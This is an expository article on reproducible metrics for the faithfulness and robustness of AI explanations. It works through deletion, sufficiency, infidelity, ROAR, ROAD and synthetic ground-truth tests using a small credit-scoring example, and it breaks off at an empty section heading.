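# Reproducible metrics for the faithfulness and robustness of AI explanations

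## What does it mean to measure the quality of an explanation?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine learning research that tries to make models' behaviour intelligible to people. Most of these models are neural networks, which compute their outputs from millions or billions of learned numbers that people can't interpret directly. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, define an explanation as a presentation of aspects of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms a human can understand. Developers use explanations to find faults, and people use them to contest decisions. Explanations are sometimes required by law. For example, a US lender that refuses someone credit must state its principal reasons, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for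 Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. A notice can be easy to understand and still fail that requirement, so researchers have tried to measure how good an explanation is.

### Three kinds of explanation

An attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. The features are entries such as income in a credit model and pixels in an image model, where the attribution usually appears as a heat map over the picture.

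A language model can also explain its own answers, either when a user asks why it gave an answer or in its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before the answer. Under the standard in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), such an explanation should mention a factor if and only if that factor changed the decision.

Other explanations describe a model's internal parts. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines one neuron (a single computing unit) whose activation rises on words like "whispered" and "announced" and falls on "is" and "are", so "speech-verb detector" is a fair label. Most neurons are harder to label. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to label the neurons of GPT-2, an early language model. The descriptions tracked the behaviour of more than 1,000 neurons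 well (a correlation of at least 0.8) but failed for the vast majority. Newer methods describe whole patterns of activity. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) outlines one such method, the natural language autoencoder, in which one language model turns an activation into text and another tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone.

It helps to distinguish between what is being explained, the explanation method and the explanation it produces. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) illustrate why in *Unifying VXAI* with a picture of a bird. If the heat map highlights the background, we can't tell from the map alone whether the model recognises birds by their surroundings or whether it relies on the bird and the method has failed. A heat map that highlights the bird is also ambiguous, because a flawed method could produce it even if the model relies on the background.

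### Five properties, and how they come apart

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what determined the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing it looks to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) illustrate the difference with a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote. It learns to produce explanations like theirs, but nothing in its training ties the words to the model's computation. They worry that a judge could read such an explanation beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistake it for the model's actual reasoning. Nauta and colleagues note that a faithful explanation can also look wrong, because a model trained on bad data learns nonsensical relations and the explanation accurately reflects them.

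Robustness is how little an explanation changes when the input, the model or the computation changes in ways that should not matter. An explanation can be robust because it ignores the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the top. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method for tracing an output back to pixels, stayed the same throughout. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes and has no access to the classifier. Such maps are convincing and stable, but they cannot show what the model learned. An explanation can also be faithful without being robust. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that removing a comma can unexpectedly change a language model's output, and when that happens, a faithful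 explanation should change too.

Clarity is how concise and legible an explanation is, judged from its form or from readers' ratings. A printout of every parameter and operation in a network would be entirely faithful but have almost no clarity.

Comprehensibility is how well people can use an explanation to form correct expectations of the model. A one-word notice reading "income" is clear, but the applicant cannot use it to predict what the model would do if their income doubled. Comprehensibility does not guarantee faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust the model and would do better at their task, even though the highlighted text played no special part in any answer.

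### From a property to a number

A metric is a procedure that turns a property, meaning a quality stated in words, into a number. One such procedure is to delete the features an attribution ranks highest and record how far the model's confidence falls. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, call the mapping from properties to metrics neither unique nor exact. Across eleven surveys, they found the same metric name used for different calculations and different names used for the same property. If two papers each report a faithfulness of 0.8, a reader therefore cannot assume that the numbers are comparable.

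Sloppy naming is only part of the problem. Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, because an explanation has to be faithful to a specific claim, and attributions and highlighted passages do not include one. If a method highlights five words in a review, a reader may take it to mean that the prediction depends on those words, or that those words would be enough to produce it. One of these claims can be true while the other is false. Metrics that test them can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders even if neither metric contains an error. The argument covers only attributions and highlighted passages, but it is persuasive there. When metrics for these explanations disagree, the evaluator has to decide which claim the explanation's use requires.

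Explanations usually can't be compared with a correct one, because nobody has it. Jacovi and Goldberg say that people cannot supply it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to write the correct explanation would not need one. Human annotations record how a person would have decided, so agreement with them measures plausibility. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) gives an example from image models, in which a training technique brought heat maps closer to the regions people had annotated, but three perturbation-based tests disagreed about whether the model trained with the technique or the one trained without it did better.

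*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) says the quality of explanations is difficult to measure because the decision process can't be observed directly. This is only partly true, since someone who has the weights can record every multiplication, but there is no agreed way to reduce billions of multiplications to a short list of reasons. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) compares the problem to judging clusters in unlabelled data, where evaluators fall back on internal criteria, and proposes building artificial cases in which the answer is known in advance. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) argues that without the right answer, one cannot establish that a metric measures what it should, but can still check that it gives similar results under similar conditions.

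### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

- Application-grounded evaluation puts domain experts to work on the real task, for instance doctors making diagnoses. The comparison that matters is how much explanations written by other humans would have helped them. This is the most direct evidence and the most expensive.
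- Human-grounded evaluation gives lay people a simplified task. They might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or say what would have to change for the output to change.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A formal definition, such as the number of features in the explanation, stands in for quality.

Doshi-Velez and Kim thought formal proxies were most appropriate once experiments with people had validated them, though they also accepted proxies for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical. Researchers have generally not waited for this validation. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. One in three evaluated its method only with hand-picked examples, and one in five ran a study with users. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation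 Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) cites a review in which 97% of the papers said that explanations serve users, but most of those papers never tested this with users.

The highest of the three levels does not always provide the best evidence, though. Studies with people are indispensable for assessing comprehensibility, but they can mislead about faithfulness. Participants tend to favour simple explanations that match what they already expected, and good performance on a task (as with the punctuation marks above) can come from something other than an accurate account of the model.

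### How two reviews order the field

Nauta and colleagues split explanation quality into twelve properties, which they call the Co-12, and group them by whether they concern an explanation's content, its presentation or its user. Dembinsky and colleagues searched more widely, for any publication that proposed a metric computable without human subjects. They found 362 such publications, merged the metrics into 41 groups, and sorted the groups by seven desired qualities. The two sets of terms roughly match the five properties used here, as follows.

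| Property | Co-12 (2022) | VXAI (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Correctness | Fidelity |
| Plausibility | Coherence | Plausibility |
| Robustness | Continuity, Consistency | Continuity, Consistency |
| Clarity | Compactness, Composition | Parsimony |
| Comprehensibility | Context (nearest match) | none; outside the review's scope |
| Not among the five | Completeness, Contrastivity, Covariate complexity, Confidence, Controllability | Coverage, Efficiency |

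The VXAI review also sorts metrics by the type of explanation they suit and by how far they intervene. Some metrics use only the explanation, while others require observing the model's outputs, altering the input, altering the model, or using specially built data or models whose workings are known. Sorting by intervention is probably the most useful to a practitioner, since someone working with a fixed system can rarely retrain it.

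Eighteen of the 41 groups of metrics assess fidelity directly, which reflects both its importance and the lack of any accepted way to measure it. Twenty-five groups apply to attributions, but Dembinsky and colleagues found published support for applying only two to natural-language explanations, the kind chatbot users see every day. Few metrics of any sort have a threshold that separates a good score from a bad one.

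### A credit score with two defensible explanations

A small example makes the difficulty concrete. A lender scores applicants with the formula

f = 4a + 3·max(b, c) + 0·d

where a stands for the applicant's repayment history, b and c are two records of the same income (say, one from the employer and one from the bank), and d is an irrelevant field. The function max takes the larger of its two arguments. For an applicant with a = b = c = d = 1, the score is 4 + 3 + 0 = 7. To "remove" a feature one has to put something in its place, its replacement value, and here that value is zero. With everything removed the score is 0.

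The simplest attribution method, leave-one-out, removes each feature alone and records how far the score drops. Without a, the score falls from 7 to 3, a drop of 4. Without b, c still equals 1, so max(0, 1) = 1 and the score stays at 7. Removing c also leaves the score at 7, because b still equals 1, and the score does not depend on d. The attributions are therefore (4, 0, 0, 0).

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made it the basis of SHAP, a widely used family of attribution methods. One starts with every feature at its replacement value, restores the features one after another, notes how much each adds when its turn comes, and averages over every possible order:

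φ(i) = average over all orders of [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

Here P is the set of features restored before i, and v is the score with only those features present. Four features can be restored in 24 different orders. Feature a always adds 4 and d always adds 0. Feature b adds 3 in the 12 orders where it comes before c and nothing in the 12 where it comes after, so its average is 1.5. By the same reasoning c gets 1.5, and the attributions are (4, 1.5, 1.5, 0).

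| | a | b | c | d | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Shapley | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 7 |

We can derive the Shapley row without listing orders. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, give the conditions that uniquely determine it. A feature that never changes the score gets zero credit, so d gets zero. Features that always make the same difference get the same credit, so b and c get equal credit. Credits for a sum of two scores are the sums of the credits for each score, so we can treat 4a and 3·max(b, c) separately. The credits also add up to the whole payoff, so b and c split the 3 equally.

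Ethayarajh and Jurafsky regard these conditions as axioms of faithful interpretation, and they object to leave-one-out because, as here, it can give two identical contributors no credit. An applicant who read (4, 0, 0, 0) would conclude that income had no effect, although it contributed three of the seven points. When the copies are imperfect, they may lose only part of their credit. In a synthetic-data experiment in *TempShap* (2026), leave-one-out gave two equally noisy copies of one signal a combined credit of about half their joint value.

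But the conditions describe a fair division, and an explanation doesn't have to divide anything. If the lender wants to know whether it can stop paying for the bank's income record, leave-one-out correctly shows that it can, provided it keeps the other income record. The Shapley value of 1.5 would suggest a loss, although removing any feature or group of features in this example never lowers the score by 1.5. *MinShap* (2026) objects more generally that a feature can receive a positive Shapley value even if it adds no information once the others are present.

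*Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) treats how a method removes features and how it summarises the effects as separate choices. Leave-one-out and Shapley, as computed here, differ only in the summary. The longer companion work, *Explaining by Removing* (2020), covers 26 methods and favours the Shapley value as the most complete summary of how a model works. Lundberg and Lee told 52 people a story about three men who earned money according to the best score any one of them achieved, again a max function, and asked how to divide the credit. The answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with the output of LIME and DeepLIFT, two other attribution methods; the study did not test leave-one-out. This supports the plausibility of Shapley values, but it cannot show that a lender asking about a single record should prefer them.

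The disagreement between the two methods can be removed by grouping related features into factors that an applicant would recognise, as researchers at the bank Wells Fargo do in the procedure for credit notices that Shanklin and colleagues analyse. If b and c are treated as a single factor, income, both methods return 4 for repayment history, 3 for income and 0 for the irrelevant field. This works only if somebody already knows that the two records measure the same thing. Without grouping, a metric that removes one record at a time will score (4, 0, 0, 0) higher, and a metric that checks whether the attributions add up to the score will score (4, 1.5, 1.5, 0) higher, even though the whole formula is known.

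## Does the prediction change when the important parts are removed?

The credit formula is simple enough that anyone can see what each feature does. With a neural network, evaluators have to find out by experiment, usually by removing the features that an attribution ranks highest and checking how much the output changes. Shanklin and colleagues compare eight published metrics that alter the input in this way. The metrics differ in which features they remove, what they replace them with and how they combine the outputs into one score, and any of these choices can change which explanation scores best.

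### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, wanted a test for image explanations that did not depend on people's ideas of which pixels ought to matter, since a classifier may well recognise cows by the grass. Their deletion metric removes pixels in order of attributed importance, a fixed number at a time, and records the model's output after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve:

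deletion = area under f(x without its top k features), plotted against the fraction removed

A lower deletion score is better, because removing the features that a good explanation ranks highest makes the output drop sharply early on. Insertion starts with everything removed and restores the features from most to least important, so a higher score is better. Both metrics use only the ranking of the features, so the attributions (4, 1.5, 1.5, 0) and (400, 2, 1, 0) get the same score.

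The credit score starts at 7 and becomes 3, 3, 0 and 0 as a, b, c and d are replaced with zero one after another. The mean of these five outputs is 2.6, and dividing it by the original 7 gives 0.371. If an explanation wrongly ranks the irrelevant field d first, the outputs are 7, 7, 3, 3 and 0, and the result is 0.571.

| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
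|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 7, 3, 3, 0, 0 | 0.371 | 0.714 |
| a, b, d, c | 7, 3, 3, 3, 0 | 0.457 | 0.714 |
| a, d, b, c | 7, 3, 3, 3, 0 | 0.457 | 0.629 |
| d, a, b, c | 7, 7, 3, 3, 0 | 0.571 | 0.514 |

These scores are means of five points. Using the area under straight lines joining the points would change the first row from 0.371 to 0.339 and the last from 0.571 to 0.589. Every ranking of these four features scores between 0.371 and 0.714 on deletion, so 0.371 is the best possible score, although a reader who expected a scale from 0 to 1 would think it mediocre.

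In the second row, deletion and insertion disagree. Restoring a and b already brings the output to 7, so insertion cannot detect that d outranks c. Deletion does detect this, because the output stays at 3 until both income records are removed.

The score can also depend on how the software breaks ties. The leave-one-out attribution from the previous section, (4, 0, 0, 0), ranks a first and ties b, c and d. Software that breaks ties by column order removes b, c and d in that order and reports 0.371, the same score as for the Shapley values. If d were the second column, the score would be 0.457, even though the explanation and the model would be the same. Of the six ways to order the tied features, two give 0.371 and four give 0.457.

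With images, the evaluator must also choose how many pixels to remove per step. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström) describes the trade-off. Small steps require running the model many times, and changing only a few pixels can trigger erratic outputs, while large steps make the curve too coarse to distinguish two explanations.

For their deletion metric, Petsiuk and colleagues set pixels to a constant, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For their insertion metric, they started from a blurred copy of the image, because the classifier might mistake an oval region on a blank canvas for a balloon. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their own method scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion with one standard classifier, while LIME scored 0.122 and 0.694.

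*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the real image and so tests the model near the input being explained. It also reports that insertion gives better scores to maps that spread importance widely. The argument for deletion holds for the first few steps, but a full deletion curve ends with a blank image, the same input that insertion starts from.

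### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, the usual pair of metrics comes from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. Here the explanation is a rationale, a set of words r taken from the input x, and m is the probability that the model gives to its original prediction:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

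sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model needed those words, and low sufficiency is good because it means the words nearly reproduce the prediction by themselves. The name "sufficiency" misleads many readers because the number measures a shortfall, so "sufficiency gap" is clearer. DeYoung and colleagues apply the metrics to an attribution by taking its top k words, where k is the average length of the human-marked evidence in that dataset.

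The top two features of the credit score are a and b. Keeping only those two leaves the score at 7, so the sufficiency gap is 0. Removing them leaves 3, because c duplicates b, so comprehensiveness is 4 out of a possible 7. It would also be 4 for a and d, even though d has no effect on the score. Naming one of two duplicates therefore doesn't raise comprehensiveness, but it does lower the sufficiency gap, which is 3 for a and d.

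To avoid depending on a single k, DeYoung and colleagues also average comprehensiveness over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. For the credit score, the drops with zero to four features removed are 0, 4, 4, 7 and 7, which average 4.4, or 0.629 of the original score. As a fraction of the original score, averaged comprehensiveness is one minus the deletion score, here 1 − 0.371. Two papers may therefore have run the same experiment even if one table marks higher scores as better and the other marks lower scores as better.

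ERASER also scores random rankings as a baseline, without which the other scores would mean little. On movie reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.058 for random, and a sufficiency gap of 0.093, against 0.330. When the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, attention weights (numbers inside the network that control how much it draws on each word) did slightly better than random on comprehensiveness, 0.105 against 0.081, but worse on sufficiency, 0.583 against 0.487.

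An example from Shanklin and colleagues shows that the choice between the two metrics can depend on how the explanation is used. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The total is 9.5, and the lender may name two reasons in its notice. Shapley values divide the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so the notice names missed payments and enquiries. Removing both lowers the risk by 5.5, and keeping only those two leaves a sufficiency gap of 4. Naming short history and missed payments would score better on comprehensiveness, since fixing those two lowers the risk by 7. But the sufficiency gap would be 6.5, because a short history adds nothing by itself.

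The two metrics rank these notices in opposite orders. The second notice is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to correct, while the first is more useful to someone asking which facts would count against the applicant by themselves. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that US credit rules do not settle the matter, since creditors need not state in a notice how much each reason contributed.

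### Comparing predicted changes with observed ones

The metrics so far ignore the sizes of the attributions, but two others treat them as predictions of how much the score will fall when features are removed. If an attribution assigns 4 to feature *a* and 1.5 to feature *b*, removing both should lower the score by 5.5, which can be checked.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, do this with a correlation. They fix a subset size, draw random subsets S of that size, and compare the summed attributions with the observed drop:

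faithfulness correlation = corr over S of ( Σ φ(i) for i in S, f(x) − f(x without S) )

The correlation lies between −1 and 1, and higher is better. Sampling may give a poor estimate, since it covers only some of the possible subsets. The correlation also does not depend on the scale of the attributions, so doubling them all leaves it unchanged.

Infidelity, from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), does penalise wrong sizes. The evaluator chooses a distribution of perturbations I, each a list of amounts to subtract from the features, and averages the squared error of the prediction:

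infidelity = average over I of ( φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )²

Here φ·I is the sum of each attribution multiplied by the change in its feature. In the credit example, the removed features all go from 1 to 0, so φ·I is the sum of their attributions. A lower score is better, zero is perfect, and there is no upper limit.

Both metrics assume that effects add up, but with max they don't. Removing b or c alone doesn't change the score, but removing both lowers it by 3. No four numbers can predict all three results, so every explanation gets something wrong. The number of features removed at a time determines which mistakes the metric detects. Averaging over every subset of each size gives the following.

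| Features removed together | Correlation, leave-one-out | Correlation, Shapley | Infidelity, leave-one-out | Infidelity, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.905 | 0 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 0.832 | 0.920 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.577 | 0.870 | 4.5 | 1.125 |

With one feature removed at a time, leave-one-out scores perfectly on both metrics because the test repeats the calculation that produced the attribution. With three removed, Shapley values score much better on both. With two removed, Shapley values score better on correlation and the methods tie on infidelity. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* presents the freedom to choose the perturbation as a strength, since many existing explanation methods minimise infidelity for some choice of perturbation. That freedom is also a reason for suspicion, because an evaluator can make a method score best by choosing the perturbation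 it implicitly optimises for.

### What goes in the gap

Every calculation so far used zero as the replacement value. Replacing this applicant's features with 1 instead changes nothing. All deletion curves stay flat at 7, comprehensiveness is 0 for every explanation, and the correlation is undefined because the drops do not vary. The sufficiency gap and infidelity are also 0, so two of the five metrics give a perfect score even though the test is uninformative.

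A replacement value of 1 is plausible. If the average applicant also has a 1 in every field, then 1 is the mean of the data. Bhatt and colleagues list the mean as one possible replacement, along with a value at which the model's output is close to zero and values supplied by a generative model. Wickstrøm and colleagues describe the same problem in images, where painting pixels black may do nothing if the background was already black. They also show that switching between common replacement values can change which explanation method ranks best.

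No replacement value is neutral, but the explanation's purpose sometimes narrows the choice. A refused applicant wants to know why they were refused rather than accepted, so Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing them with someone who only just qualified. The official guidance gives a similar benchmark as one example, the average among applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo researchers' procedure allows such a reference, but their illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every field. With that profile, a field can appear as a reason for refusal even if the applicant already met the standard for approval in it.

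### Importance or confusion?

The credit formula gives a sensible answer whatever numbers go into it, but a neural network may not do so on inputs unlike its training data, such as a photograph with half its pixels painted grey, or an applicant whose employer reports no income while the bank reports a good salary. If the output drops on such an input, the cause may be the loss of important features or just the strangeness of the input. This is the out-of-distribution objection, and it applies to every metric above.

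Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the confusion can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet image with the average colour, a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects had survived the damage, but the original model couldn't use it.

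That result is damaging for plain deletion scores on images, at least when the evaluator removes a large share of the pixels. If removing random pixels destroys nearly all accuracy, removing the pixels that a good explanation ranks highest can't lower it much further. The result is weaker evidence against removing a handful of words or one field of a credit application, where the altered input may well resemble something the model has seen. The three main replies to the objection each change a different part of the experiment.

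### Retraining after removal

The first reply, by Hooker and colleagues, is ROAR (remove and retrain). The evaluator computes an attribution for every image in the training and test sets and replaces the top-ranked pixels of each with the average colour. The evaluator then trains a new model from scratch on the altered training set and measures its accuracy on the altered test set. The lower the accuracy, the better the explanation method. Since the new model is trained only on altered images, the altered test images should not fall outside its training distribution.

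They tested 18 variants of attribution methods on three image datasets, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels, and ran a parallel experiment that kept the top pixels instead. This required 540 altered datasets with five models trained on each, or 2,700 training runs. Three popular basic methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation) matched or did worse than a random ranking, though they had appeared to work on the same images without retraining. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from 15 noisy copies of an image, did no better than random either. Squaring the maps before averaging them, or taking their variance, did far better.

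It is less clear how far these results apply to the model that needed explaining, because ROAR computes the attributions from one model and measures accuracy on others. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but defend the design. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original model too. If it does not drop, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels carried the same information, in which case accuracy should fall sharply once the last copy is removed.

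This defence fails if we change the credit example slightly. Suppose the lender's model is 4a + 3b and does not use c, although b and c are equal for every applicant in the data. The correct attribution is (4, 3, 0, 0). Removing b from this model's input lowers the score by 3. But if we remove b and retrain, the new model gets the same information about income from c and is just as accurate. ROAR would therefore rate b as unimportant, even though the original model got all its information about income from b.

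The artificial test that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR has a related problem. They generated data with 16 features, of which only the first four were informative about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed the features in what they call the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until they began removing the informative features. They conclude that the test without retraining was misleading.

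But their formula also adds shared noise to the features, and a well-fitted linear model will use the 12 uninformative features to estimate that noise and subtract it. Removing those features brings the noise back. On this reading, the original model did depend on them, and the test without retraining detected that dependence. Their "worst" ranking is the worst description of which features predict the label, but not necessarily of which features the model uses.

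*GANMEX* (2020), which uses ROAR in its own evaluation, similarly says that the metric indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, because it scores a series of retrained models. This can help, for instance, when deciding which data to collect, but it does not show why a particular model refused a particular applicant. ROAR also cannot score a single explanation, since it needs attributions for the entire dataset.

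*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; presented at a workshop in 2026) gives a cleaner counterexample. The data have two features, and the label always equals the first. A faithful map points to whichever feature the model uses, which is sometimes the second. A map that always points to the first feature contains no information about the model, yet it gets a better ROAR score, because removing the first feature always removes the information that determines the label.

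They then looked for the effect in real images by blurring attribution maps before running ROAR. Blurring does not use the model, so it cannot add information about it. But one standard blurring filter improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a second filter that also thickens the map improved it in 74. Blurred maps remove pixels in solid patches, which removes more information about an object than removing scattered pixels does, because neighbouring pixels contain largely the same information.

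This experiment is not quite decisive, because blurring might genuinely improve a map by smoothing away noise that hid what the map already contained. Song and colleagues' comparison of two random rankings is stronger evidence. On a dataset of bird photographs, removing half the image as randomly scattered pixels left retrained accuracy at 71%, while removing half as one random rectangle left it at 28%. Neither ranking depends on a model, so the entire difference comes from the shape of the removed area. They recommend reporting how patchy the maps are alongside any ROAR score, which would help readers discount the bias but would not remove it.

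### Making the removal harder to notice

The location of the removed pixels can also reveal the answer. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which a model must say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation highlights the object, so the evaluator blanks it out. A retrained model can then solve the task by finding the blank, so accuracy stays high and the good explanation gets a bad ROAR score.

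They state the problem in terms of mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. Let C be the class, x′ the altered image and M the mask, the record of which pixels are gone:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines the accuracy that a retrained model can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the surviving pixels, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third is the information the mask would add for someone who already had the altered image. If the removed pixels are replaced with one flat colour, the altered image shows the mask, so the third term is zero and all the information leaked by the mask counts toward the left side.

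The leak is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on only the masks, without any pixel values, for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. With the masks from one method, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier that saw the full images.

ROAD (remove and debias) replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little random noise. Each direct neighbour has a weight of one sixth and each diagonal neighbour one twelfth. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the evaluator solves for all the missing values together. The filled area looks like a smudge, which is much harder for a network to detect than a grey patch. ROAD then scores the original model without retraining it.

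Rong and colleagues tested this on eight attribution methods. They ranked the methods once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first, then compared the two rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. With flat filling, the correlation was −0.01 with retraining and 0.01 without. With the new filling, it rose to 0.61 and 0.58. The new filling also raised the correlation between rankings with and without retraining, from 0.15 to 0.84 for most important first and from 0.09 to 0.94 for least important first. Rong and colleagues therefore consider retraining unnecessary. Skipping it cut the time to score one explanation method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

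For images, ROAD looks like the best of the three replies because it takes little compute and tests the model that made the prediction. However, consistency does not prove that the scores are right, because two procedures can agree by sharing a bias. Song and colleagues repeated their blurring experiment on ROAD, and the two filters improved the score in 78 and 76 of the 81 comparisons, slightly more often than with ROAR.

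More realistic filling also removes less of the information that other features can predict. In a credit application, the equivalent of filling from neighbouring pixels is to predict a missing field from the others. If b is missing, the obvious prediction is the value of c, which is 1. This restores the applicant's original record, so the test shows no effect from b, even for the model 4a + 3b, which depends on it.

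### Training the model to accept gaps

Hooker and colleagues remark that a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way. The third reply is to train the model to do so. During training, or in a short round of further training (fine-tuning), the developer blanks out random features of each example and has the model predict the answer from the rest. The model learns that the replacement value means "missing", so the evaluator can then run an ordinary deletion or sufficiency test without giving it an unfamiliar kind of input.

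F-Fidelity, which Zheng, Shirani and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a recent version. It fine-tunes the model on random masks, and at test time it limits how much it removes so that inputs stay close to those used in fine-tuning. Because the training masks do not depend on the explanation under test, the model cannot learn to infer the answer from the shape of a particular method's mask, as it can in ROAR. F-Fidelity also needs much less computing, since it uses one fine-tuned model for every explanation method and every fraction removed, while ROAR needs new models for each.

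However, the fine-tuned model is still a different model. The earlier model, 4a + 3b, ignores c, a second income record that always equals b in the data. If we fine-tune this model while randomly setting features to zero, it can do better by using c whenever b is missing. One formula that does this is 4a + 3·max(b, c), the credit score this section began with. The attribution (4, 3, 0, 0) was exactly right for the old model, but it looks wrong when tested on the new one, because removing b alone no longer changes the prediction.

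This problem disappears if the lender uses the mask-trained model for its decisions, because the test and the explanation then concern the same model. This requires planning before deployment and accepting any accuracy lost to the extra training. An outside evaluator who receives a finished model can't do this, but can still run plain deletion or ROAD on it. They can also report the score of a random ranking next to every result, so that readers can see how much of the drop would occur if features were removed at random.

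## Can an explanation be checked against a known answer?

Removal tests infer what a model relies on from its reaction to altered inputs, and the alteration can distort the result. Some evaluators avoid this by building a case in which they know beforehand what a correct explanation would contain. They generate the data from a formula, stage the images, or train a model to rely on a cue they planted. (Researchers also build networks with known circuits and language models with planted behaviours, but those test other kinds of explanation.)

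### Data made from a formula

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduced XAI-Bench, a library of synthetic datasets. The evaluator draws features from a known distribution with a chosen correlation between them, computes the labels with a known formula and trains a model on the result. Because the distribution is known, the evaluator can calculate the model's average output when only some of the features are given. These averages are used to compute the trained model's Shapley values, which serve as the answer key. A method's GT-Shapley score (GT for ground truth) is the correlation between its attributions and the key.

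The table shows scores for a neural network whose features had a correlation of 0.5, and for a decision tree trained on data that imitates a real wine-quality dataset. SHAPR is a version of SHAP for correlated features, and MAPLE and breakDown are other attribution methods. Higher scores are always better.

| | Neural network, GT-Shapley | Wine, GT-Shapley | Wine, ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.945 | 0.549 |
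| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.825 | 0.780 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.745 | 0.738 |
| MAPLE | 0.530 | 0.685 | 0.818 |
| breakDown | −0.127 | −0.064 | 0.625 |
| Random numbers | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.698 |

SHAPR matches the known answer most closely on both datasets, but on the wine data it has the worst ROAR score, below the score for random numbers.

The answer key is also only as good as the choice to use Shapley values. In the credit score example, leave-one-out would be rated less accurate against such a key, even though it correctly computes how much the score changes when each input is removed.

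Shapley values also depend on what "removing" a field means. The earlier model, 4a + 3b, ignores c, although c always equals b in the data. Suppose every field averages zero and the other fields are unrelated to income. If removing b means drawing a new value for it without regard to c, the Shapley values are (4, 3, 0, 0). If it means averaging over applicants who share the remaining values, then knowing c reveals b, and the values are (4, 1.5, 1.5, 0). Liu and colleagues call the first version true to the model and the second true to the data, and they recommend the first for explaining why a model refused a loan. But they define their metrics with the second, which is the version SHAPR estimates. SHAPR's lead over SHAP on these metrics is therefore weak evidence that it would serve a refused applicant better.

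### What predicts the label and what the model uses

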